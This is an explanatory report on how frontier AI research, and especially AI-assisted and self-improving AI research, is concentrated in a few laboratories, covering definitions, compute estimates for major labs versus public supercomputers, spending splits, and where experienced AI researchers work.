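# The concentration of frontier AI research in a few laboratories, and who can build and evaluate self-improving AI systems

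## What self-improving AI research is, and how concentrated the field has become

In self-improving AI research, AI systems do part of the work of making better AI systems. For most of the field's history, people did all of that work. They thought of changes to a model, wrote the code, ran the experiments and read the results. By 2026, the companies that train the most capable models had handed a good deal of it to the models. Few companies train such models, because doing so takes huge numbers of specialised chips, very large datasets and skilled people who are hard to find. As a result, a small group of organisations, nearly all of them in the United States or China, has the best tools for speeding up AI research and most of the knowledge of how well those tools work.

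### The basic terms

A frontier laboratory is an organisation, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. There is no official list, and the boundary is unclear because a developer can have a model close to the top for a time and then fall behind.

A model on its own only turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. To do research, it also needs somewhere to run code, files to read and a record of what it has already tried. A scaffold is the program that supplies these things. It gives the model a goal, then repeatedly runs the command the model writes and returns the result, until the task is finished or the budget is spent. A model in a scaffold becomes an AI research agent when it does AI research by writing code, running experiments and interpreting results. Automated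 AI research is the work that such systems do, whether or not a person directs them.

A small example is a preprint of November 2026, which The Rio Times reported in *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors at six US universities gave a model access to its own 27 billion weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. They also gave it graded answers to practice maths problems and a workspace for running Python code, with no internet and no training tools. The model could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit to the weights, and then had to submit the edit or withdraw it. Everything in this set-up apart from the model is scaffold. In eight sessions under a second protocol, the model submitted an edit in three and withdrew in five. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems that the model had never seen.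 Three smaller versions of the model made no edit or broke themselves.

The team could do this because the model was open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and alter them. Some licences still forbid commercial use, and most developers withhold the training code. Access through an application programming interface (API) is more common. Customers send requests to a model on somebody else's computers without holding the weights. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, classifies 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 as available through an API.

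Developers keep some models entirely in-house, so the best research agent at a given moment may well be one that nobody outside its developer can use. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before public release or without it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models behind Anthropic's fastest work in the autumn of 2026 were three unreleased systems, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended between July and October. At OpenAI, the practice is established enough that the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model launch, has a section on it.

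### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems then do the next round of improvement better. People in the industry use the term much more loosely. According to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, some developers apply it to any AI feedback on improving a model, and others only to AI that pursues that goal entirely on its own. The term covers three quite different situations.

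In the mildest form of self-improving AI research, AI helps human researchers. An engineer asks a model for code, then checks what it writes. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told reporters that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that produce the next. The amount of AI-written code has grown. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, because its model Claude wrote much of the code while the engineer directed and reviewed it.

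Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Coding is also only part of a researcher's job. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, used standard economic assumptions to work out what the figure would imply for a researcher's total output. He concluded that coding agents alone more than doubled it, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his modelling.

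In a stronger sense, self-improving AI research means that AI runs whole research tasks under supervision. A person chooses the problem and judges the result, and the agent does the work in between. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, where "leading" meant that Claude could complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. In the same month, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Each company measured itself by its own definition. A figure like 26% also depends on how a laboratory divides its work into tasks, and tasks can differ in importance.

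In the strictest sense, self-improving AI is AI that designs and builds its own successor unaided. The Indian Express defines the term this way, and most of the fear about it concerns this sense. No laboratory had reported such a system by late 2026. Elon Musk came closest to promising one. He said in March that people were gradually dropping out of the development process at his company xAI, and that full automation had not arrived but might come by the end of the year and no later than 2027. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers an outside view of Anthropic. The company's co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized it in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that AI is speeding up the research but cannot yet make the most important contributions to model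 training on its own.

According to system card passages reproduced in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rated its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "High" for AI self-improvement on 17 November 2026. It was the first model at that level that the company had released to outside users. The rating, which is below "Critical" on OpenAI's scale, is a judgement about what the model can contribute to AI research. OpenAI did not claim that Astra had built a successor.

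The size of an improvement is also a separate matter from whether it is recursive. In the university preprint, every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not add up from one session to the next. This is a modest kind of self-improvement, and it is not recursive. Sakana AI, a small Tokyo laboratory that opened a "Recursive Self-Improvement Lab" in June 2026, traces its work under that name back to a 2024 project in which a language model invented and wrote a new method for training language models. That is a long way from a machine that builds its own replacement. Whether a headline announcing that recursive self-improvement has begun is true therefore depends on how strictly the term is meant.

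### How to measure concentration

The standard measure of concentration is the combined share of the largest few organisations. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 OECD policy brief, reports that the top three providers of cloud computing, the rented data centres on which much AI work runs, had a combined share of 74% in 2023.

The shares are easy to add up, but someone must first choose what to measure. For AI developers it could be revenue, users or compute (the processing power for training, experiments and serving customers), and the ranking may depend on the choice. The OECD also notes that data on market shares is hard to obtain. A combined share describes only one point in time. It would be 74% whether the same three firms had led for twenty years or three newcomers had replaced the old leaders the year before.

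Counting notable models can measure concentration without sales data. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a database of models that its staff judge noteworthy because they advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or drew many citations. Stanford HAI uses this database for its yearly counts. In 2025 OpenAI had 19 such models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, together 42 of 95, or about 44%. That share is rough because the tallies seem to credit a joint model to every partner.

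Model counts are limited because they give every model the same weight. Alibaba outranks Anthropic by 11 to 7, but few people would conclude that Alibaba was the stronger laboratory. Stanford HAI itself warns that the database is a hand-picked selection, not a census. It also leaves out models that developers have not disclosed, which matters when internal models do the research. The field looks much less concentrated in a few American firms when measured by papers. China leads the world in AI publications and citations, and it accounted for 41 of the hundred most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

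A third way to measure concentration is to track how often the lead passes from one laboratory to another. Unlike the other two, this measure shows how secure the current leaders are. But it requires a definition of "lead", and it covers only models that are on sale or have been tested publicly. A laboratory could lose the lead among those models while keeping a better one for its own researchers.

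### From universities to companies

Universities and companies shared AI research for decades. Then deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, became the main technique and favoured whoever had the most data and computing power. Industry's share of the ten largest AI models, as a three-year average, rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. These figures use model size as a proxy for capability, which was reasonable for the period.

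Industry's share of publishing grew more slowly. Papers with at least one industry co-author made up 22% of those at leading AI conferences in 2000 and 38% in 2020, so academics still contributed to most of the literature after they had almost stopped building the largest systems. Companies did basic research as well as applying it. Google researchers devised the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and companies put it into products almost immediately.

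The newest counts show no return. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025:

| Origin | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 87 | 91.6% |
| Industry and academia together | 5 | 5.3% |
| Other | 2 | 2.1% |
| Academia alone | 1 | 1.1% |

The index has no separate category for government. Models from state institutes presumably fall under "other", in which case there would be at most two, but the index gives no way to confirm this. Industry's 91.6% share doesn't show a decline from 96% in 2021, because the older figure covers only the ten largest models and the newer one covers a much wider set.

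Universities have declined as producers of notable AI models. Between 2014 and 2025, Stanford and Tsinghua University in Beijing each produced 26 notable models and Carnegie Mellon University produced 25, compared with 191 from Google. Stanford and Carnegie Mellon do not appear in the chart of leading organisations for 2025 alone. Tsinghua appears with four models, at least three of which must have been joint work, because only one notable model that year came from academia alone.

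The figures above come from the April 2026 PDF edition of Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), which uses a copy of Epoch AI's database from 12 February 2026. The PDF lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China, while the web edition lists 59 and 35. The counts probably differ because the web edition uses a later copy of the database, to which Epoch AI keeps adding both new and older models, but the web page gives no date for its data. The ratio between the two countries is about 1.7 to 1 in both editions. South Korea is third in the PDF with five models, and France, Canada, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom have one each.

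### Few organisations and strong rivalry

The OECD's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (2025) contains a finding that points the other way. It begins tracking the "AI economic frontier", the best performance a buyer can get at each price. For each month, it scores the language models on sale using an index of common benchmarks and records their price per token, the fragment of text by which developers charge. A model is on the frontier if no rival offers the same quality for less.

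The number of developers with a model on the frontier rose from two to eight in three years, according to the OECD's 2026 update of the work. Developers typically kept a place there for only a few months, and established technology giants lost theirs just as specialised newcomers did. Over roughly the same period, from January 2024 to April 2026, the number of developers of such models rose from 9 to 47, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. Yet the same economists call the market "highly oligopolistic" (an oligopoly is a market with only a handful of sellers).

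The leading AI firms can change places quickly while the number of plausible contenders grows slowly, because entering the field is very expensive and staying ahead in it is very hard. A firm that already has the chips, data and staff for one large training run can start another, so a firm that falls behind in spring may lead again by autumn. A university department without those resources cannot compete.

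The rise from two to eight developers should also be discounted somewhat, because the count starts from a low base, when the market was barely a year old. The economic frontier runs from cheap models to expensive ones, so a developer can earn a place on it with a modest model at a very low price. Having eight developers on this frontier therefore doesn't mean that eight organisations can train the strongest model of the day, which is the number that matters for research on self-improvement.

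It is harder to say whether laboratories will keep overtaking one another. The OECD lists "self-improving AI capabilities" among the features of the market for large models, and lasting leadership through cumulative learning among its risks. The laboratory with the best research agents would improve its next model fastest, get better agents from that model, and keep them for its own staff. Open-source development makes a lasting lead less likely, because it lowers the cost of entry and lets followers build on what others have done. The OECD's figures stop in April 2026, and at Anthropic the amount of code per engineer began its steepest climb only that year. The figures are therefore good evidence that leads were short-lived before laboratories relied heavily on research agents, but they give little indication of whether that will continue.

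Customers benefit from having eight rivals and falling prices, though their bills can still rise if agents use enough tokens per task. The number of sellers matters little to people outside the laboratories who want to take part in this research or judge it. For them, it matters more who has the chips, people and agents to build systems that improve AI, and who can repeat the results that laboratories announce, since the models and training code often stay inside. Someone also has to be able to check the laboratories' own accounts of how fast and how safely they are moving. McCandlish, writing from inside one of the laboratories, acknowledged that outside observers and policy makers struggle to get a clear sense of the research's speed because most of it happens within frontier laboratories.

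## How computing power is divided among companies, universities and states

Organisations use the same kind of specialised chip to train AI models, test ideas for new ones and answer customers' questions. The number of chips an organisation can use therefore limits how many AI experiments it can run, whether people or research agents design them. A handful of American laboratories have far more chips than any university. Even so, the five best-supplied laboratories probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a smaller share than people often claim.

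### A common unit for different chips

AI chips differ so much in speed that simply counting them would be misleading. Epoch AI, which also keeps the database of notable models, instead measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak processing speed of a single H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022.

*Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains how Epoch AI converts chip counts into H100-equivalents. Epoch takes the peak number of 8-bit operations (calculations on low-precision numbers) a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 can perform about two-thirds as many, so 700,000 of them count as roughly 460,000.

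These are theoretical speeds. Epoch AI acknowledges that chips have different strengths and weaknesses, and a fast chip can spend much of its time waiting for data. The estimates also count all the chips a laboratory has available, including idle ones. The unit works well for comparing fleets that differ several-fold, but a 10% gap between two laboratories means very little.

### Owning, renting and using

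Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Google alone owned roughly a quarter of the total, the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. They rent them from cloud companies, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave in OpenAI's case and Amazon and Google in Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's parent company owns an enormous number of chips, but DeepMind can use only some of them because the parent rents many to outsiders, including Anthropic, and needs more for advertising and other products.

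Renting lets a young company reach the frontier without building data centres, but leaves it dependent on its rivals. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and both they and Microsoft rent it chips, resell its models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). In May 2026 Anthropic also agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had used for its own models, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. xAI is now part of SpaceX and is called SpaceXAI, so one frontier laboratory's parent company is a major supplier to another laboratory.

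The terms of Anthropic's computing contracts vary considerably. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists contracts with Google, Microsoft and Amazon that run until 2033 or 2036 and that Anthropic can leave only if the supplier breaks them. Either side can end the SpaceXAI deal on 90 days' notice once its initial periods end in early 2027. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic now also plans to set up its own data centres.

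### What the five largest laboratories used

No frontier laboratory publishes a full count of its chips, so Epoch AI estimated the laboratories' compute from power capacity, spending and ownership. It published its first estimates for the end of 2025 in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) and refined them in September. Some of the estimates rest on much better evidence than others.

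The best evidence is for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this capacity into chips by assuming that OpenAI added each generation of Nvidia chip in the proportions in which Nvidia sold them, and dividing the power by what each type of server draws. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives a similar figure of 1.64 million. The biggest risk to the estimate is that OpenAI's power figures include cooling and other building loads, in which case the total would be just over 1 million.

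Epoch's May estimate for Anthropic was 1 million or more H100-equivalents, and its September median was 1.19 million. The main evidence is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. Because OpenAI had reason to understate a competitor's capacity, Epoch allowed for a larger error. It also assumed that Amazon's less power-efficient Trainium2 chips made up about half of the fleet, for an average of 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

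Anthropic's chips at known sites support the estimate. One Amazon campus in Indiana had about 470,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic at the end of the year, and Anthropic rented many more chips elsewhere. The spending figures fit the estimate less well, because Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, while its estimated power capacity was about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they do.

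xAI is easier to estimate because most of its chips sat in two data centres that the company had described publicly. Colossus 1 had about 276,000 H100-equivalents and the first phase of Colossus 2 had about 278,000. Adding rented chips and some smaller sites gives 600,000 to 700,000.

For Google and Meta, the hard part is estimating how much of the parent company's computing power goes to frontier AI. Epoch starts with the 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned and subtracts nearly a third as not yet installed, leaving 3.4 million. Google's finance chief had said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind-related work, including running Gemini models for customers, used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest. That averages to 46%, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

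The same procedure for Meta starts with 2.3 million owned and 1.7 million installed. Epoch assigns about half of the installed total to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's frontier division, and the rest to the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Including a small amount of rented capacity, the laboratory had about 1 million. Epoch describes the split as rough, and the true figure could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.6 million.

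These estimates also depend on which chips are counted. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI does not control. Epoch leaves those chips out, and including them could add up to 25% to OpenAI's total. OpenAI earned some money from them in 2025 but could not have switched them to research.

### Their share of the world total

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but data centres need time to install them. About 16 million were running at that point if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

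In the May estimates, OpenAI had 1.7 million, Anthropic a little over 1 million and xAI about 0.65 million, or roughly 3.4 million together. Their share of the world's working AI compute was therefore:

- 3.4 ÷ 16 = 21%, with the three-month delay;
- 3.4 ÷ 12 = 28%, with the six-month delay.

Adding the Google and Meta laboratories raises the total to about 6.1 million, or 38% of 16 million, using the September medians in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Dividing 6.1 million by 12 million gives 51%, but this overstates the share because a longer delay also means that Google and Meta had fewer chips running. Correcting for this lowers the five laboratories' total to about 5.6 million, or 47% of 12 million. "Less than half" is therefore a reasonable summary, though the ranges for Google and Meta are wide enough that the true share could be above half.

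The rest of the world's compute probably went to a range of users and applications, according to Epoch, such as smaller language-model developers, companies running open-weight models, and AI for images, biology, robotics and recommendations. Very little of this compute is available to outsiders, since much of it is already reserved under long-term contracts. The five companies that own most of the chips also decide who can rent them, and two of those companies have frontier laboratories of their own.

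### Whether the share will keep growing

OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, or roughly fourfold a year. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. If the leading laboratories' computing power keeps growing faster than the world total, their share will rise.

Epoch illustrates this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute. Suppose they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share is then multiplied by 4/3 each year, so after *t* years:

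share = 0.20 × (4/3)^*t*

Under this formula, a starting share of 20% would grow to 41% after two and a half years (0.20 × 2.05) and 84% after five years (0.20 × 4.21). A starting share of 15% would reach 63% after five years. The formula cannot hold for long, because a starting share of 20% would pass 100% before the end of the sixth year.

The illustration still fits the laboratories' recent spending fairly well. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, in November 2026 Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Chips also become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a threefold rise in spending can buy almost four times the compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

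Limited chip supply may keep the laboratories' share from rising that far. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that chip production in 2025 was limited by shortages of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into one unit. The hourly cost of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more than its compute could provide. In the third quarter it committed $5 billion to short-term capacity at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

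Money is the other possible limit. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. For now, OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the industry by taking chips that would otherwise go to others. Once they use most of the chips, they can grow only as fast as the world's total supply. Fourfold growth would then require investment to more than double every year, which Epoch thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the whole economy.

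The limit on financing is probably still some years away. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, citing Anthropic, which secured a huge expansion in computing power when its revenue was small by comparison. By November 2026 the company had signed commitments of about $895 billion, half of them due before December 2030. A shortage of chips looks like the more immediate constraint.

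### Research and serving customers

For the study of self-improving AI, the compute a laboratory reserves for research matters more than its total compute, because a chip serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time.

In 2025, OpenAI spent roughly $8 billion, about half of its compute spending, on research and development. Epoch AI converts this to about 900,000 H100-equivalents. The research share was higher in 2024, when most of the research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

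OpenAI's accounts suggest that research may have taken more than half of its spending on compute in 2025. The company spent $19.18 billion on research and development that year and $7.5 billion on the direct costs of its products, TechSpot reported, but the research figure includes salaries and other costs besides compute. The audited figures first appeared in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified them.

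OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, then its main cloud provider, allow a closer comparison. *OpenAI, adding it up*, by the blogger capefearadvisors, lists $10.59 billion for research (64%) and $6.05 billion for products (36%). Those payments may cover more than compute, and OpenAI also had other suppliers. The evidence seems to support a research share of between half and two-thirds.

OpenAI's share-offering documents cannot settle the question, because the company filed them confidentially and has put off its listing until 2027. Anthropic made its own public in October 2026. They are the best source on how a frontier laboratory spends its compute money, though they still leave some of the split to be estimated. Tom's Hardware calculated the following for the first half of each year:

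- In 2025, Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute. At least $1.20 billion of this, just over half, went on training, research and internal use.
- In 2026, it spent $8.95 billion. At least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds, went on the same three things, and only $2.38 billion on serving paying customers.

The figure is a minimum because Anthropic does not report what free access to Claude costs, so the outlet subtracted the largest plausible amount. Research spending grew about fivefold in a year, while serving costs a little more than doubled. Over the same period, Anthropic could not meet customer demand, but it kept most of its compute budget for building and studying models rather than using more of its chips to serve customers.

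The "internal use" in these figures includes Anthropic's own staff running Claude, so some of the research money pays for AI research agents. That part is probably growing. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month by October 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Laboratories can also change how they divide their chips between research and customers. Anthropic manages its chips as a single pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive, as CNN Chile reported in *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). If research agents became much better at running experiments, a laboratory could give them chips that had been serving paying customers. It would lose revenue, but it would not have to buy more chips or wait for a data centre, whereas a university has no such reserve to draw on.

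### Universities and public computers

Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). Typical respondents could use one to eight chips for days or weeks at a time, and many of those chips were older and slower than the H100. The survey is small and predates most of the growth described above.

The Brown team also calculated that researchers with only four chips could train Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, in 18 days. Its developers had used 64 chips for three days. Academics can therefore still train small models from scratch if they can wait longer, but frontier models are far larger.

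Governments have built shared supercomputers to give researchers more computing power. Britain's largest, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia superchips, each about as fast as one H100 at 8-bit arithmetic. Germany's JUPITER, partly funded by the European Union, opened that September with about 24,000 chips of the same type. The table compares both with Epoch's September estimates for the laboratories.

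| Organisation or machine | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | 90% interval | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its staff; customers through its products |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its staff; customers through Google's products |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Its staff; customers through its products |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its staff; customers through Meta's products |
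| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its staff; customers through its products |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 | – | European researchers and companies, by application |
| Isambard-AI | about 5,400 | – | British researchers and companies, by application |

The company rows include compute for serving customers. Counting only the half used for research, OpenAI still had about 165 times as much compute as Isambard-AI and nearly 40 times as much as JUPITER. OpenAI can also use a large part of its compute on one problem, while the public machines divide their time among many projects, including climate models and other science unrelated to improving AI.

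Individual allocations are small as a result. The EU's "AI factories" combine a public supercomputer with support for start-ups and researchers, and JUPITER hosts one. Under the 2025 access rules, a company that already knew how to use such machines could get up to 50,000 chip-hours through a "fast lane", and had to submit a fuller application for more. Fifty thousand chip-hours would run about 23 chips continuously for three months. That is generous by the standards of the Brown survey, but it equals only about three minutes of OpenAI's research compute.

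State-backed institutes in China are harder to place on this scale because Epoch's estimates of chip use so far cover only American laboratories, and the institutes' own disclosures are patchy. In 2021, Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-funded institute in Shenzhen, trained the language model PanGu-α on 2,048 Huawei chips, equal to roughly 500 H100s. That was a large run for a public institute at the time, but it is weak evidence of how much computing power such institutes have now.

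The United States has taken two approaches. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation has run as a pilot since January 2024, gives researchers and teachers time on existing federal and university supercomputers, along with cloud credits and other help from companies. The table omits NAIRR because it pools many kinds of resources and has no single capacity figure.

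The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is meant for scientific discovery and centres on the Department of Energy's national laboratories. A month earlier, the department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. If the chips match the Blackwell model in Epoch's calculations, Solstice would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents, ten times as many as JUPITER. It would be slightly smaller than Colossus 1, all of which Anthropic rents.

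## Where experienced AI researchers work

Chips are of little use without people who know which experiments to run on them. In the United States, most AI researchers work outside universities, and companies pay the best of them several times what a top professor earns. It is much less clear how many of the most experienced researchers work at frontier laboratories. Several studies sort AI researchers by employer, age, citations or academic rank, but there seems to be no published breakdown of any laboratory's research staff by experience.

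### Universities and industry

The most thorough evidence comes from pay records. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) matched people who had published scientific papers to confidential job records held by the US Census Bureau, and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. They counted people as AI researchers if they had published more on AI and closely related topics than in any other field. The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

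"Industry" here covers everyone who worked outside colleges and business schools, including people at hospitals and banks. The sample also leaves out engineers who have never published a paper, and it ends a year before ChatGPT appeared. The 68% therefore measures how far researchers had moved away from universities, but not how many had gone to the few companies that train frontier models.

The researchers in industry are younger than those at universities. Their median age fell from 39 to 37 over the period, while the median at universities stayed at about 42. Among the best-paid tenth of industry researchers, the median age fell from 44 to 41.

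### Where new doctorates go

The figures for new graduates are more recent. Stanford HAI's *Education* (2026), another chapter of the AI Index, uses the Computing Research Association's Taulbee Survey of computing doctorates in the United States and Canada. The table shows how many new AI PhD graduates entered each sector, with percentages of the three-sector total.

| Sector | 2010 | 2022 | 2024 |
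|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 76 (49%) | 280 (77%) | 288 (65%) |
| Academia | 72 (47%) | 79 (22%) | 145 (33%) |
| Government | 6 (4%) | 3 (1%) | 9 (2%) |

Industry's share in 2024 drops to just under 63% if the total includes graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in other work.

Almost all the growth since 2022 went to universities, and Stanford HAI concludes that this challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from academia. The growth weakens the claim that companies take every promising graduate. But new PhDs are the least experienced researchers in the field, so a department can hire more of them while losing its best-known professors. The figures also don't separate temporary research posts from permanent ones, or frontier laboratories from other companies.

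Government hired only nine of these graduates in a year across two countries, which would not fill many posts at national laboratories and public evaluation institutes.

### How many professors have left

Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities, fully or partly, between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded start-ups. In their update, published in the AI Index (2021), departures fell from 42 in 2018 to 33 in 2019, and 28 of those 33 professors had tenure. Carnegie Mellon lost the most over the whole period, with 16 departures, followed by Georgia Tech with 14 and the University of Washington with 12.

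These numbers are small compared with the roughly 6,600 computing faculty in the United States and Canada in 2024–25, though only some of those faculty work on AI. The losses mattered partly because they included Geoffrey Hinton, who went to Google, and Yann LeCun, who went to Facebook. Both later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. There seems to be no comparable count of departing professors for the years since 2019, the period in which the laboratories grew fastest.

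Studies that follow authors rather than professors find that the people who move to industry are younger. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, measured the flow of researchers between universities and companies and looked for its causes. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), a later paper by Jurowetzki and others, used the publication database OpenAlex and found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* describes a model built on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than researchers with ten years of experience and average citations.

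The two kinds of study are compatible. Gofman and Jin counted only professors, so they were bound to find mostly senior people, while the publication databases also include doctoral students and junior researchers. The typical person who leaves a university for a company is therefore probably someone in their thirties with an unusually good record, rather than a senior professor. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70% of those who moved were still in industry five years later, so many of today's senior people in industry probably became senior there.

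### Why the same few employers attract them

Many ideas for improving large models can only be tested on a lot of chips. Academics typically have a handful, while OpenAI has hundreds of thousands for research alone. A researcher who wants to test an idea at full scale has to join a company that can run the experiment or persuade one to run it.

Akcigit and colleagues found some evidence of this in the timing of moves. After 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the share of academics under 40 who left each year for large, established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share leaving for other firms stayed at 2.6%. The study defines an established firm as one at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees, which excludes OpenAI, founded in 2015. Google turned 20 in 2018, so part of the rise may come from Google moving into the established category.

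Higher pay makes it easier to choose industry. In 2021 the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned at least $1.94 million in 2015 dollars, up from $595,000 in 2001. The equivalent threshold at universities rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap between the two grew fivefold, while the same gap for scientists in general grew by 75%. The industry figure is probably too low because it excludes unexercised stock options, and stock can make up a large part of the pay at a fast-growing laboratory.

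Ordinary moves to industry also pay well. Academics who made them ended up earning 63% more than similar academics who changed university. AI researchers at universities earned an average of only $87,000 in 2021, though that figure includes doctoral students and part-time teachers. These records have no separate figures for government institutes or individual laboratories. One of the few known salaries from a frontier laboratory dates from 2016, when OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's former students, more than $1.9 million, according to Gofman and Jin.

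Some academics have held university and company posts at the same time. Anasse Bari of New York University told Fortune (2025) that this had become less common because companies were offering academics millions of dollars to work for them full-time. Other professors told the magazine they had seen no change.

Access to unreleased models is a newer attraction of working at a frontier laboratory, because normally only the laboratory's own staff can use them. Researchers who leave lose that access, and if AI agents built on these models make them much more productive, they lose more with each new generation. This is a plausible reason to stay, but no survey seems to measure how much it influences researchers' decisions.

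These attractions reinforce one another. Good researchers help a laboratory build better models, which bring in revenue and investment. The laboratory can then buy more chips and raise pay, and both attract more good researchers. Heath (2026), in *The AI frontier is closing*, reported from a meeting of researchers and executives in San Francisco where the main worry was that talent, compute and data were becoming concentrated in a few closed laboratories. The organiser, the Laude Institute, promotes open research, so the views expressed there are not a fair sample of opinion in the field.

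### What universities and evaluators lose

Doctoral students need supervisors who know the field. Gofman and Jin studied the effect of losing them, using data on 504 people who graduated from 84 North American universities between 2010 and 2018 and then founded AI start-ups. Universities where departures of tenured AI professors were one standard deviation higher had nearly 5% fewer future founders graduating four to six years later, and those founders' start-ups raised about 20% less early funding. Departures of untenured staff had no significant effect.

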